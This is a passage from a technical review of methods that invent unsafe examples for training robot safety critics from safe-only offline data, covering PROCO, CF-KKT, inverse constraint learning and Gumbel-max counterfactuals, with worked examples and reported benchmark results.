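Some control theorists use similar reasoning to obtain guarantees. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020), Robey, Hu and colleagues learn a safety function from safe trajectories and prove it valid under limits on how quickly the dynamics can change. In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021), Lindemann, Robey and colleagues give checkable conditions that also involve the density of the data. If a condition holds with some margin at every recorded point, and nothing changes fast enough to use up that margin before the next point, the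 condition also holds between those points. Both approaches need a model of the dynamics.

### Inherited labels in FASP

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) presents FASP, an offline method that copies labels. FASP first scores each recorded state and action by the largest discounted cost in the steps that follow. With the paper's discount of 0.95 and threshold of 0.5, a state counts as unsafe if the recording contains a violation at most 13 steps later.

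FASP then trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each state-action pair into a short code and reconstructs the pair from it. Each reconstruction differs slightly from its original but is given the same label, and FASP uses both to train a classifier that separates safe pairs from unsafe ones. This relies on two assumptions that Tao and colleagues call mild: that reconstructions resemble the real data, and that similar actions in similar states lead to a similar number of violations. The second assumption is false for two similar states on opposite sides of the boundary.

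How much harm this does depends on the recording. Suppose a robot drives into a wall at 2 m/s without braking and is recorded ten times a second. Its states are labelled unsafe from 2.6 metres onward, but it could still have stopped in time until it was 1 metre away, so a small reconstruction error around 2.6 metres is harmless. Near misses are more dangerous. If the robot brakes fully at 1.01 metres and stops a centimetre from the wall, the recording contains no violation and all its states are labelled safe. If the state at 1.01 metres is then reconstructed 5 centimetres closer to the wall, it keeps the safe label, even though the robot would crash from there.

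On nine benchmark tasks, FASP had an average normalised cost of 0.08 and an average reward of 0.72. FISOR, an offline algorithm that uses the worst-value rule to find feasible states, had an average cost of 0.25 and an average reward of 0.48. Nearly all of FISOR's cost came from one task, Ant-Run. None of the experiments removes the inherited labels, so how much the labels contribute is unknown.

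### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

Another way to get unsafe examples from safe recordings is to take actions the demonstrator would have been unlikely to take. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) uses such examples to train a control barrier function. This function is positive at safe states and negative elsewhere, and at every safe state some action keeps it from falling below zero. A filter then changes the task policy's actions as little as possible to keep the function positive.

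One method trains a network to predict how likely the demonstrator was to take each action in each state. It draws random actions at a recorded state, keeps those whose predicted probability density is below a threshold, and uses a learned dynamics model to predict the state one step after each. These predicted states serve as unsafe examples. Simulating only one step keeps them close to the recorded data, where they are most useful for locating the boundary.

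In two simulated tasks with camera images, the filter greatly reduced constraint violations. A robot heading straight for its goal spent 46.72% of its time in an obstacle or outside the room without the filter, and 0.28% with it. A car driving straight ahead in a corridor with corners spent 81.00% of its time against a wall without the filter, and 1.56% with it. A simpler filter that only blocked improbable actions reduced these violation rates to 2.48% and 8.78% at its strictest setting, but it interfered with the policy much more.

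In this method, "unsafe" means "unlike the demonstrations". In the navigation task, actions unlike the demonstrations are mainly those that would have caused a violation, because Castañeda and colleagues recorded random movements and discarded every trajectory that hit the obstacle or left the room. A cautious human driver would also leave out many harmless actions, such as braking hard in an empty corridor, and the method would count the results of those actions as unsafe.

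The method also assumes that no recorded state is already infeasible. The logs that Xue and colleagues describe, in which an operator stops the robot just before a collision, break this assumption. The navigation test can't reveal this problem because its robot follows speed commands and can stop at once. Training enforces the barrier conditions only at sampled points, so the filter doesn't guarantee safety.

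Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, likewise train a filter to avoid unfamiliar states as well as unsafe ones. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, object that both methods depend on which states the demonstrator visited and tend to underestimate the safe region. They train their own barrier function on recorded transitions rather than imagined rollouts. However, a method that creates violations of a particular rule needs the rule itself and a way to predict how the robot could break it.

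### How PROCO creates violations

PROCO combines a written description of the constraint with a learned dynamics model. Xue and colleagues designed it for datasets from which all violations are missing, and it can be added to existing offline algorithms. It works as follows:

1. Train seven neural networks to predict the next state from the present state and action. Keep the five that predict best on held-out data.
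2. Give a language model a description of the constraint and of the robot's observations, and have it write a cost function in Python. The prompt asks for a function that is "a little more conservative" than the constraint.
3. Test the function on 100 real unsafe samples, all of which it should flag, and on the safe dataset, of which it should flag between 10% and 30%. If it fails, tell the language model by how much and ask again, up to ten times. If no version passes, use the closest one.
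4. Relabel the whole dataset with this cost function.
5. Start from recorded states, add random noise to the current policy's actions, and roll the dynamics model forward. The default length is a single step. A predicted transition counts as a violation if any of the five networks puts the robot in a state that the cost function flags.
6. Keep the rollouts that contain a violation and discard the rest.
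7. Train the safety critic on the relabelled recordings and these rollouts. Train the reward critic and the policy on the original dataset only.

In one task, the robot had to stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The language model's first function flagged hazards within 0.3 metres and pillars within 0.45 metres, which covered only 2% of the safe data. Its second function used thresholds of 0.6 and 0.75 metres and covered 40%. Its third used 0.45 and 0.6 metres.

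This caution gives the labels a margin for error. If the dynamics model misplaces the robot by less than 15 centimetres, the function with the 0.45-metre radius still flags every prediction whose true outcome is within 0.3 metres of a hazard. A margin can also make up for gaps in the observations. For a walking robot with a speed limit, the observations include only the speed at the end of each step, and the robot may have moved faster in between. With a margin of 5% below the limit, the function for this robot caught 98 of the 100 unsafe samples. With 10% it caught 99, and the language model then widened the margin to 15%.

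For the rollouts, PROCO modifies the worst-value rule so that it uses the most dangerous prediction:

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{s' \in \hat{T}(s,a)}\ \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

Here T̂(s,a) is the set of next states the networks predict, and h takes two values, as before. If four networks predict that the robot stops short of the wall and one predicts contact, the update uses the predicted contact.

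Discarding the harmless rollouts biases the critic further toward labelling states infeasible. Discarding swaps that end in a collision has the opposite effect and makes risky actions look safe. PROCO estimates the minimum over actions with a weighted average that gives low values more weight, nine times as much in the navigation tasks. If safe actions have a value of −1 and violating ones +1, the average is positive when the data for a state contain more than nine violating actions for each safe one. The critic then labels the state infeasible, even though the data include a safe action.

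### The assumptions behind the safety update

Xue and colleagues prove that their update identifies every infeasible state under two assumptions. First, every infeasible state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps, H*, whatever the agent does. For the robot at 2 m/s, recorded ten times a second, H* is 10 because full braking lasts one second. Second, the networks' predictions always include the true next state. The discount γ must also be close enough to 1. If h is −1 for safe states and +1 for unsafe ones, γ^H* must exceed one half, so γ must be above about 0.933 for this robot.

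They concede that the second assumption rarely holds. Their second theorem replaces it with a limit δ on the model's error per step, and a constant K that links errors in the predicted state to errors in h. For an infeasible state that leads to a violation t steps later, the critic's value is then at least

$$(1-\gamma^t)\,h_{\min} + \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[h(s_t)] - \gamma^t\,t\,K\delta.$$

The last term grows with the number of steps. With γ = 0.99, Kδ = 0.1, and a violation that is certain to occur three steps away, the bound is about 0.65, so the critic is sure to label the state infeasible. At ten steps the bound is about −0.10, which no longer guarantees that label. This is the formal argument for the cautious cost function, which brings the flagged region closer to the infeasible states so that a short rollout can reach it.

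The theorem is less useful for machines whose movements are almost deterministic. Under the error measure behind δ, two very precise predictions count as completely different even if they are only a millimetre apart, so δ can be large for a model that is good enough in practice.

A third theorem needs no assumption about the model's accuracy. Adding PROCO to an algorithm never lowers the safety value of a recorded state, except where the value stays above zero and the state therefore remains infeasible. This is because PROCO keeps only violations, which can raise the estimated danger but never provide evidence of safety. However, a critic that labels every state infeasible would also satisfy this theorem.

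### Results on 17 tasks

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, in which simulated robots must follow safety rules. In 12 of them a robot navigates among hazards, and in the other 5 it has to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. They removed every violation from the training data except the 100 unsafe samples per task used to check the cost function. So PROCO still uses some real violations, but it doesn't train the critic on them.

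PROCO was added to three offline algorithms, FISOR, CAPS and LSPC. The table shows averages over the 17 tasks, with three training runs each. Rewards are scaled so that 1 equals the reward of the best trajectory in the dataset and 0 that of the worst.

| Algorithm | Normalised cost, alone | Normalised cost, with PROCO | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Reward, alone | Reward, with PROCO |
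|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 2 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Violations fall substantially for all three, but the threshold for "safe" is lenient. A task counts as safe if its cost is at most 10 per episode (a normalised cost of 1), although the paper defines the problem with a limit of zero. FISOR with PROCO averaged exactly zero cost in only two tasks, both speed-limit tasks.

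The loss of reward is also severe. In six tasks, FISOR with PROCO earned a reward of 0.03 or less, about as low as the worst trajectory in the dataset. An agent that barely attempts its task can easily avoid violating constraints. The tradeoff was better in some speed-limit tasks. With PROCO, the four-legged Ant kept about half its reward (0.52 instead of 1.01), and its cost fell from 10.47 to zero.

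### Which parts of PROCO matter

Xue and colleagues removed the parts one at a time from the version with FISOR to find out what each contributes. The numbers of safe tasks come from their results for each task.

| Version | Normalised cost | Safe tasks | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete PROCO | 0.60 | 15 | 0.14 |
| No rollouts, only relabelled recordings | 1.27 | 7 | 0.19 |
| Rollouts, but recordings not relabelled | 1.01 | 9 | 0.17 |
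| No added noise in the rollouts | 0.86 | 10 | 0.14 |
| Cost function without extra caution | 1.51 | 10 | 0.17 |
| Cost function not checked against data | 1.45 | 8 | 0.15 |
| All rollouts kept, and used for every critic and the policy | 0.58 | 13 | 0.05 |

Relabelling the recordings with a cautious rule, without adding any generated states, lowers the average cost from 10.70 to 1.27, which is 93% of the total reduction. Rollouts without relabelling do about as well. Most of the improvement seems to come from giving the critic any violations at all, and combining both sources brings the remaining tasks under the threshold. Relabelling is probably the better first choice for anyone with a reliable rule and many recorded near misses, since it requires no dynamics model.

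The checks on the cost function matter about as much as the rollouts. The average cost was 1.35 when the language model got at most one round of feedback, and it fell to 0.90 with up to five rounds and 0.60 with up to ten. The experiment removes the tests on unsafe samples and safe data together, so it doesn't show how much the 100 real violations contribute. Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well as the default language model, o4-mini, but with DeepSeek R1 the cost was 0.97. Xue and colleagues note that a human expert could write the cost function instead.

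### Why one step works better than five

Xue and colleagues found that the average cost rose from 0.60 with one-step rollouts to 0.87 with two steps and 4.41 with five, even though longer rollouts should find more violations because the robot has more time to reach one. The increase came almost entirely from the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn. In the speed-limit tasks, the cost stayed below 0.5 even with five steps.

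At five steps, PROCO is much worse than relabelling alone. The third theorem rules out the explanation that the extra rollouts made the critic underestimate danger. More likely, false violations spread over so many states that the critic could no longer guide the policy toward safer ones.

de Freitas, Ziakas and Russo (2026), in *Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models*, measured how quickly such predictions go wrong. Their model predicts compressed camera images of a robot arm moving a cube, five frames at a time. After one prediction the average error was 3.40, after two it was 6.10, and after ten it was 16.54. Two states picked from the data are about 7.4 apart on average, so after two predictions the model is nearly as far off as a random guess from the dataset. For this reason de Freitas and colleagues store only single-step transitions.

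Their experiments measure task success instead of safety, but they also support PROCO's decision to train the reward critic on real data alone. When they used invented transitions to train only the policy, the arm succeeded in 90.7% of attempts. When they also used them to train the critic, success fell to 30.7% and varied widely between training runs. The two setups differed in other ways too, so the critic may not be the only cause. In PROCO, using the rollouts to train every critic and the policy cut the reward from 0.14 to 0.05.

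### Agreement with a critic trained on real violations

Xue and colleagues checked the labels more directly by training a second FISOR critic on many additional real violations and comparing its classifications with PROCO's. The two agreed on most states. PROCO classified almost no states as feasible that the second critic classified as infeasible, so nearly all the disagreements were cases where PROCO was too cautious, which fits the low rewards. The second critic is also a learned network, so agreement with it doesn't prove that the boundary is in the right place.

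Real violations can replace generated ones only if they are plentiful. With a tenth of the benchmark's violations, FISOR still had an average cost of about 7, compared with about 0.75 when PROCO was added. With all the real violations, adding PROCO still reduced the cost but also reduced the reward somewhat.

PROCO can't handle constraints that depend on unobserved information, and it doesn't work with camera images, because vision-language models can't yet write accurate cost functions for them. It also needs someone who can state the constraint. If nobody can, a method has to infer the constraint first. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) does this from safe demonstrations before labeling new trajectories.

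## Can violations be inferred when the constraint is unknown?

PROCO needs someone to state the rule, but an expert's choices can reveal an unstated rule. Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward of −1 for every metre it drives. The straight path to the loading bay is 10 metres long and would earn −10, but an expert operator steers the robot along a 12-metre detour, which earns −12. If the operator wants the highest reward and obeys every rule, the straight path must break one. An algorithm can then store the straight path as a violation, even though nobody drove it or explained what is wrong with it.

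The conclusion follows only if the operator cares about this reward, knew of the straight path and chose carefully, and if the robot could physically have driven that path. Research on this kind of inference is called inverse constraint learning, or inverse constrained reinforcement learning.

### From cheaper paths to forbidden cells

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) gives an algorithm for this inference for robots with known dynamics. The algorithm samples paths that reach the same goal as the demonstration at a lower cost. It then divides the space into cells and looks for a set of unsafe cells such that every demonstration visits only safe cells and every lower-cost path visits at least one unsafe cell.

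Knowing that at least one cell on a path is unsafe is weak evidence when the path crosses ten cells. Chou and colleagues therefore also generate paths that change only a short piece of a demonstration, ideally a single point. If the altered path scores better on the task objective and enters only one new cell, that cell must be unsafe. In a test on a grid of 25 cells, four demonstrations alone left 256 possible sets of unsafe cells, and adding the better-scoring paths reduced them to 3.

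Even perfect demonstrations leave much of a forbidden region unidentified. Chou and colleagues prove that an algorithm can be certain that a state is forbidden only if it lies within one time step's travel of the region's edge. Any path that goes deeper also crosses the edge, which is enough to explain why the expert avoided it. A rule that doesn't force the expert onto a worse path leaves no evidence. If no shorter path crosses a forbidden room, the demonstrations look the same as they would if the room were allowed. A robot trained on them may later get a task whose shortest path runs through that room.

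Later methods replaced the grid. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) picks the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable, and *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains a neural network to represent the constraint, so the approach works in continuous, high-dimensional settings. But these methods usually let the learning agent explore, which can cause the violations engineers want to avoid.

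*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) introduces ICSDICE, which works from a fixed dataset. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that ICSDICE estimates which patterns of states and actions would earn more reward than the expert did. Each such pattern must contain at least one forbidden state-action pair, so the algorithm assigns a cost to a pair that the expert never used. But it needs a second dataset, from policies that may break the constraint, to estimate these patterns.

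### How CF-KKT generates violations from safe demonstrations

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, remove the need for that second set. Their method, CF-KKT, replaces the missing recordings with rollouts from a learned dynamics model:

1. Train a network on the expert's transitions to predict the next state.
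2. Train a value network on the same recordings to estimate how much discounted reward the expert went on to earn from each state.
3. Take a recorded state and the 24 expert actions that follow it. Add random noise to every action, and repeat this to get 64 altered sequences.
4. Run the expert's actions and each altered sequence through the dynamics model, starting from the recorded state.
5. Score each rollout by its discounted reward over the 24 steps plus the discounted estimated value of its final state.
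6. Keep the altered rollouts that score higher than the expert's, and treat them as violations.
7. Train a constraint network on the demonstrations as safe examples and the kept rollouts as unsafe ones.

The value of the final state matters because a rollout could otherwise win by sprinting for 24 steps and then falling over.

Although the rollouts start from demonstrated states, many of their actions are extreme. In the simulated robot tasks, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and the algorithm clips every motor command to the range from −1 to 1. More than 60% of the altered commands therefore end up at exactly −1 or 1. The dynamics model has to predict the effects of these commands, even though it was trained only on the expert's commands.

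### Why a better-paying rollout must break the constraint

Zhang and colleagues justify step 6 with a lemma about an ideal version of the score:

$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^H V^*(s_H).$$

Here H is the number of steps in the rollout. V*(s_H) is the highest reward that the robot can still earn from the final state without breaking the constraint, or −∞ if every continuation breaks it. The lemma assumes that the expert's trajectory is the best permitted one and that the dynamics are exact. If an altered rollout then has a higher J than the expert's, at least one of its H steps breaks the constraint. The proof is by contradiction:

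1. Assume that the altered rollout has a higher J but none of its steps breaks the constraint.
2. If every continuation from its final state breaks the constraint, J is −∞, which can't be higher than the expert's.
3. Otherwise, join the altered steps to the best permitted continuation. The joined path obeys the constraint throughout, and it earns exactly J.
4. The rest of the expert's trajectory is the best permitted path from the state where the alteration starts. If a better one existed, the expert could have switched to it and improved the whole trajectory.
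5. The joined path therefore can't earn more than the expert, which contradicts the assumption.

CF-KKT replaces V* with the value network's estimate, which can invalidate the argument. In the warehouse, suppose the forbidden part of the straight path lies between 5 and 6 metres from the start, and a rollout covers only the first 3 metres. The robot still has to go around the forbidden part, so V* is at most −9 and the rollout's total is at most −12, which is no better than the expert's. But if the network's estimate ignores the forbidden part, it is −7 and the total is −10. The algorithm then stores the rollout as a violation, even though no step broke the rule. Such errors are likely because the value network learns only from states the expert visited, and the expert was never on the straight path.

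### Pushing the whole rollout toward "unsafe"

The lemma shows that one step breaks the constraint, but CF-KKT trains on the average over all of them. Let ĥ be the learned constraint function, which is positive where the network predicts a violation. The loss for each kept rollout is

$$\Big(\max\Big\{m - \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\hat h(s_t,a_t),\ 0\Big\}\Big)^2,$$

where the margin m is 1 in the robot tasks and 2 in the mazes. Training raises ĥ on all 24 steps until their average reaches m. A loss that followed the lemma exactly would require only the largest ĥ in the rollout to be positive. Zhang and colleagues prefer the average because it provides a training signal at every step and makes the loss smoother. They also found that most steps in the kept rollouts did break the constraint.

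That won't be true of every constraint. In the warehouse, only one metre of the straight path is forbidden, but the loss pushes all ten toward "unsafe". The demonstrations counteract this only at the start and the goal, where they overlap with the path. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) instead treats the states on higher-reward trajectories as unlabelled, and uses a distance measure to select those that can reliably be labelled infeasible.

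The other half of CF-KKT's loss applies to the demonstrations. It uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. Roughly, either the expert is away from the constraint's limit and no small change would increase the reward, or the expert is at the limit and any small change that increases the reward would violate the constraint. The loss penalises a constraint function that fits neither case. It also penalises marking an expert's step as a violation, and keeps ĥ near zero on the demonstrations to stop the network from rating them all as extremely safe.

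The exact conditions link every time step to the next. Training with the linked version failed numerically in two robot tasks and ruined the reward in the others, so Zhang and colleagues apply the conditions to each transition separately.

They also tested each half of the loss alone, on recordings from policies worse than the expert's. The network marked every transition in all five robot tasks as unsafe with only the rollout half, and accepted too many transitions in four of the five with only the KKT half. On average, the share of transitions it accepted differed from the correct share by 0.53 with the rollout half, 0.23 with the KKT half, and 0.12 with both.

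### Results in mazes and on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues compared the learned and true unsafe regions in four mazes with hidden obstacles. They measured overlap as the area the two regions share, divided by the area of their union. The average was 0.707 for CF-KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE, even though ICSDICE also received 7,000 transitions that could include violations.

To compute this score, they labeled the highest-rated 15% of the grid unsafe for every method. This makes methods with different scales comparable, but it fixes the size of the predicted region in advance. The score therefore measures whether a network rates the right places as most dangerous, and a network could score well even if its own boundary were in the wrong place. The fixed size also limits the score, since even a perfect ranking would get only 0.67 if the true region covered 10% of the grid.

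In a planning test, which is closer to practical use, a simulated vehicle spent 4% to 9% of its time steps in the unsafe region with CF-KKT's maps, depending on the maze, and 14% to 21% with ICSDICE's maps. Even with the true map, the figure reached 6% in one maze because the vehicle's controller cut corners.

The robot tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. CF-KKT learned each constraint from about 50,000 expert transitions, and ICSDICE also received 200,000 suboptimal ones. The table gives the number of time steps in violation per 1,000-step episode, averaged over ten training runs.

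| Robot | What the hidden constraint forbids | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, CF-KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | Moving forward faster than 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
| Ant, joint limit | Moving four of its joints too fast | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
| Hopper | Bending the foot joint beyond 0.3 | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| HalfCheetah | Going behind position −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% |
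| Walker | Moving forward faster than 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% |

CF-KKT also earned more reward than ICSDICE in the Ant joint-limit and Hopper tasks, and somewhat less in the other three. The HalfCheetah result is only weak evidence of improvement, because both methods varied by about 50 to 60 violations between training runs. The Walker still broke its speed limit 74 times in 1,000 steps, so it did not learn to follow the limit strictly.

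The phrase "without unsafe data" describes only how CF-KKT learns the constraint. Zhang and colleagues trained the robots' policies on the suboptimal recordings as well, after removing the transitions that the constraint network marked as unsafe, so someone with only safe demonstrations could not repeat this part of the experiment.

If the form of the rule is known and only a number is missing, the altered rollouts are unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues recovered the missing number from a single demonstration by searching for the value that best satisfies the KKT conditions. For the HalfCheetah's limit of −3, their method estimated −2.98, while ICSDICE estimated −1.23. For an Ant with the same position limit, their method estimated −2.05, which would forbid some allowed positions. ICSDICE estimated −3.99, which would let the robot go almost a full unit past the limit.

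### How many of the inferred labels are correct?

Zhang and colleagues also compared the kept rollouts with the true constraints, which they had hidden from the method. The last column of the table is the area under the curve for the trained constraint network, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Robot | Rollouts with at least one violation | States in violation | First step in violation | Last step in violation | Network's ranking |
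|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 100% | 84.8% | 87% | 81% | 0.831 |
| Ant, joint limit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.616 |
| Hopper | 92.2% | 74.9% | 8% | 72% | 0.602 |
| HalfCheetah | 95.3% | 86.7% | 0% | 83% | 0.993 |
| Walker | 100% | 96.9% | 100% | 95% | 0.705 |

In every task, at least 92% of the labels are correct by the lemma's standard of one violation per rollout. Accuracy is lower when each state is judged separately, and a quarter of the Hopper's states are wrongly labelled as violations. For the Hopper and the HalfCheetah, labels are least reliable in the early steps because a change in motor commands takes time to affect a joint's angle or the robot's position.

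It's unclear how much of this accuracy comes from comparing rewards. Zhang and colleagues show that violations are 1.3 to 3.8 times as common in the kept rollouts as in the suboptimal recordings, but a comparison with the rollouts that the method rejected would be more informative. With most motor commands at their extremes, the Ant might exceed its joint limit in nearly every rollout, whether or not the rollout has a higher reward.

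The check also applies the true constraint to the states the dynamics model predicted, without replaying the actions in the simulator. A predicted state can therefore count as a correct violation even if those actions would have taken the real robot somewhere else.

In the Ant joint-limit task, every label is correct, but the network ranks unseen states only slightly better than chance. If all the unsafe examples come from wild movements, a network can learn to recognise wild movement instead of the joint limit. High label precision alone therefore does not show that a safety critic will find the boundary.

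### When the detour has another explanation

An operator who takes the detour out of carelessness produces the same recording as one who obeys a rule. Chou and colleagues allow for this with a tolerance δ. If the expert's cost is at most a fraction δ above the best possible, only paths that cost less than the expert's cost divided by 1 + δ can be inferred to break a rule. In the warehouse, δ = 0.1 gives a threshold of 12/1.1, or about 10.9 metres, so the straight 10-metre path still counts as a violation. With δ = 0.25, the threshold falls to 9.6 metres, and that path can no longer be labelled a violation. When they tested a version of this on people in a driving simulator, the learned map had a larger error than in any of their other experiments.

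CF-KKT has no such tolerance and keeps any rollout that scores even slightly higher than the expert's. The paper describes the demonstrations as locally optimal, meaning that no small permitted change would improve them, but the lemma needs the best permitted trajectory overall. An operator might take the best route around the left side of a building when a shorter permitted route exists on the right. The lemma would then imply that the right-hand route is forbidden. Zhang and colleagues say they don't expect the assumptions to hold exactly and use the score as a soft criterion, supported by the measured label precision. The maze experiments offer some evidence that the method tolerates imperfect demonstrations, because the experts' routes came from a planner on a coarse grid and a simple controller and were probably not quite optimal.

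An inferred constraint can fit the demonstrations well and still be wrong. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) predicts that, if the demonstrations are suboptimal, its method will learn a different constraint that makes them optimal.

The operator may also care about something that the reward leaves out, such as a smooth floor for a fragile load. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) addresses this by estimating the expert's cost function together with the constraint, within a chosen family of formulas. Without such restrictions, infinitely many pairs of rewards and constraints explain the same behaviour, as noted in the survey. Demonstrators with different aims can help separate rewards from constraints. If one person wants speed, another comfort and another low energy use, but all avoid the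 same strip of floor, a shared rule becomes the more likely explanation. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) estimates shared constraints and individual preferences together from such data.

Zhang and colleagues tested CF-KKT with a learned reward in place of the exact formula. Violations stayed about the same in the Ant speed-limit and HalfCheetah tasks, but rose from 15.3 to 67.0 in the Ant joint-limit task. They trained the reward network on the true reward's values and gradients, so the test covers small errors in the right reward but not an expert who was pursuing a different one.

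Ignorance is harder to allow for, because an operator who doesn't know that a door leads to the loading bay will take the long way around every time, and nobody can guess the right δ for that. A more thorough search makes the problem worse, because it may well find permitted shortcuts that the expert never considered. CF-KKT, for example, tries 64 alterations at each of 256 starting points. Recordings from other people who know the building would help, because a single rule-abiding trip through the door shows that it is allowed.

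Errors in the dynamics model can produce false violations even if the expert is perfect. A model trained on careful driving may underestimate how far the robot skids at full power. In the model, an altered rollout can take a corner faster than the real robot could, earn more than the expert and be labelled a violation. Selecting rollouts that score higher than the expert's favours those for which the model overestimates the reward. PROCO still checks each predicted state with a written cost function, but CF-KKT labels rollouts by their predicted reward. Zhang and colleagues list this dependence on the model among their method's limits, along with the need for a known, differentiable reward, loss weights that depend on the environment, and the separate treatment of time steps.

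### An inferred constraint depends on the expert's robot

Even with a perfect expert and an exact model, the demonstrations don't show which states break the rule and which are merely infeasible. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that an expert who avoids only the forbidden states behaves exactly like one who also avoids every infeasible state. In the braking robot example, no expert would be 0.9 metres from the wall at 2 m/s, so the recordings can't show whether a rule forbids that state or the robot can't stop in time. Qadri and colleagues also prove that an idealised form of constraint learning recovers the set of forbidden and infeasible states together.

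This helps when training a safety critic for the same robot, because recordings rarely provide infeasibility labels. But the inferred boundary includes that robot's stopping distance. If the original robot needs 1 metre to stop from 2 m/s, a robot with brakes half as strong needs 2 metres, so the learned constraint would let it come a metre too close.

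## When do chance, hidden causes or other agents make an invented outcome wrong?

An invented label depends on what would have happened after an action nobody took. Even with a clear rule and a good dynamics model, the correct label may depend on luck, on something the driver saw that wasn't recorded in the log, or on how other people would have responded.

### Redrawing chance or keeping it

A warehouse robot can pass a tall stack of pallets on the left (action a) or on the right (action b), but it can't see whether anyone is standing on the far side. Coming too close to a person is a violation, which happens with probability 0.3 on the left and 0.1 on the right. In one recording, the robot went left without a violation. What would have happened if it had gone right?

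One can answer by sending the robot right with chance drawn afresh. This is an intervention, and it causes a violation with probability 0.1. A strict counterfactual is about that one occasion, with everyone standing where they stood. The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided such questions into three steps, which Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, apply to reinforcement learning:

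1. Infer the noise. The robot passed safely on the left, so nobody was standing there.
2. Change the variable. Replace "left" with "right" and leave everything else alone.
3. Predict the outcome, using only the chance events that remain possible after the first step.

A strict counterfactual starts by inferring the hidden conditions from what happened, a step that an intervention skips. This step matters because the answer depends on how the chance events that make one action go wrong would affect the other. For example, two different warehouses could fit the same probabilities. In one, a single person is sometimes behind the stack. In the other, a group gathers on the left and sometimes spills over to the right.

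| Where people are standing | Share of occasions, single person | Share of occasions, group |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere near the stack | 60% | 70% |
| Only on the left | 30% | 20% |
| Only on the right | 10% | 0% |
| On both sides | 0% | 10% |

The safe pass on the left rules out the second and fourth rows. With a single person, 70% of occasions remain, and someone is on the right in 10% of all occasions, so the counterfactual risk is 10/70, or 1/7. With a group, the risk is 0, and other warehouses give values in between. All these warehouses produce the same logs because the robot can pass each stack on only one side at a time, so no amount of data can show which warehouse it is in. *WhatIf* proves that the same problem arises when outcomes are continuous.

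A safety critic estimates the risk of going right at the next stack, where people will be standing somewhere new. That risk is 0.1 in both warehouses, so the critic doesn't need the answer. Strict counterfactuals also average 0.1 across all recordings, as a lemma by Oberst and Sontag implies. With a single person, the counterfactual risk of going right is 1/7 for each of the 70% of left passes that were safe and 0 for the rest. With a group, it is 0 for the safe passes and 1/3 for each of the 30% with a violation.

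But this average is correct only if it includes the recordings with violations. If a log contains only safe passes, strict counterfactuals give 1/7 or 0 instead of 0.1, and in the second warehouse the critic would learn that going right carries no risk. Selecting recordings by their outcome causes this error, much as it does in hindsight relabelling. With such a log, it is better to resample the random events than to keep the recorded ones.

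Strict counterfactuals are more useful for explaining an incident. Suppose the robot went left and came too close to someone. Going right would certainly have avoided this in the single-person warehouse, but in the other warehouse it had a one-in-three chance of not avoiding it. Courts face this question in malpractice cases, where a patient must show that the injury would not have happened without the doctor's mistake. Oberst and Sontag designed their method to pick out the patient records in which a proposed treatment policy would probably have changed the outcome most, so doctors can review them.

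Keeping chance fixed can also help when comparing two plans. *WhatIf* proposes a planner that rejects a new plan if it is too likely to do worse than the current plan would have done in the same situation. Switching from left to right has a 10% probability of causing a violation that going left would have avoided when there is a single person, and 0 when there is a group. Running both plans under the same chance events also makes the comparison less noisy without changing the average difference between them. If their results vary equally and have a correlation of 0.9, a tenth as many simulated runs give the same precision.

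### How a Gumbel-max model picks one answer

To compute a single counterfactual, one has to assume something about how actions share chance. The simplest model lays the possible outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks a random point. Oberst and Sontag show with four outcomes why this is unsatisfactory:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
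| Probability under the recorded action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the other action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

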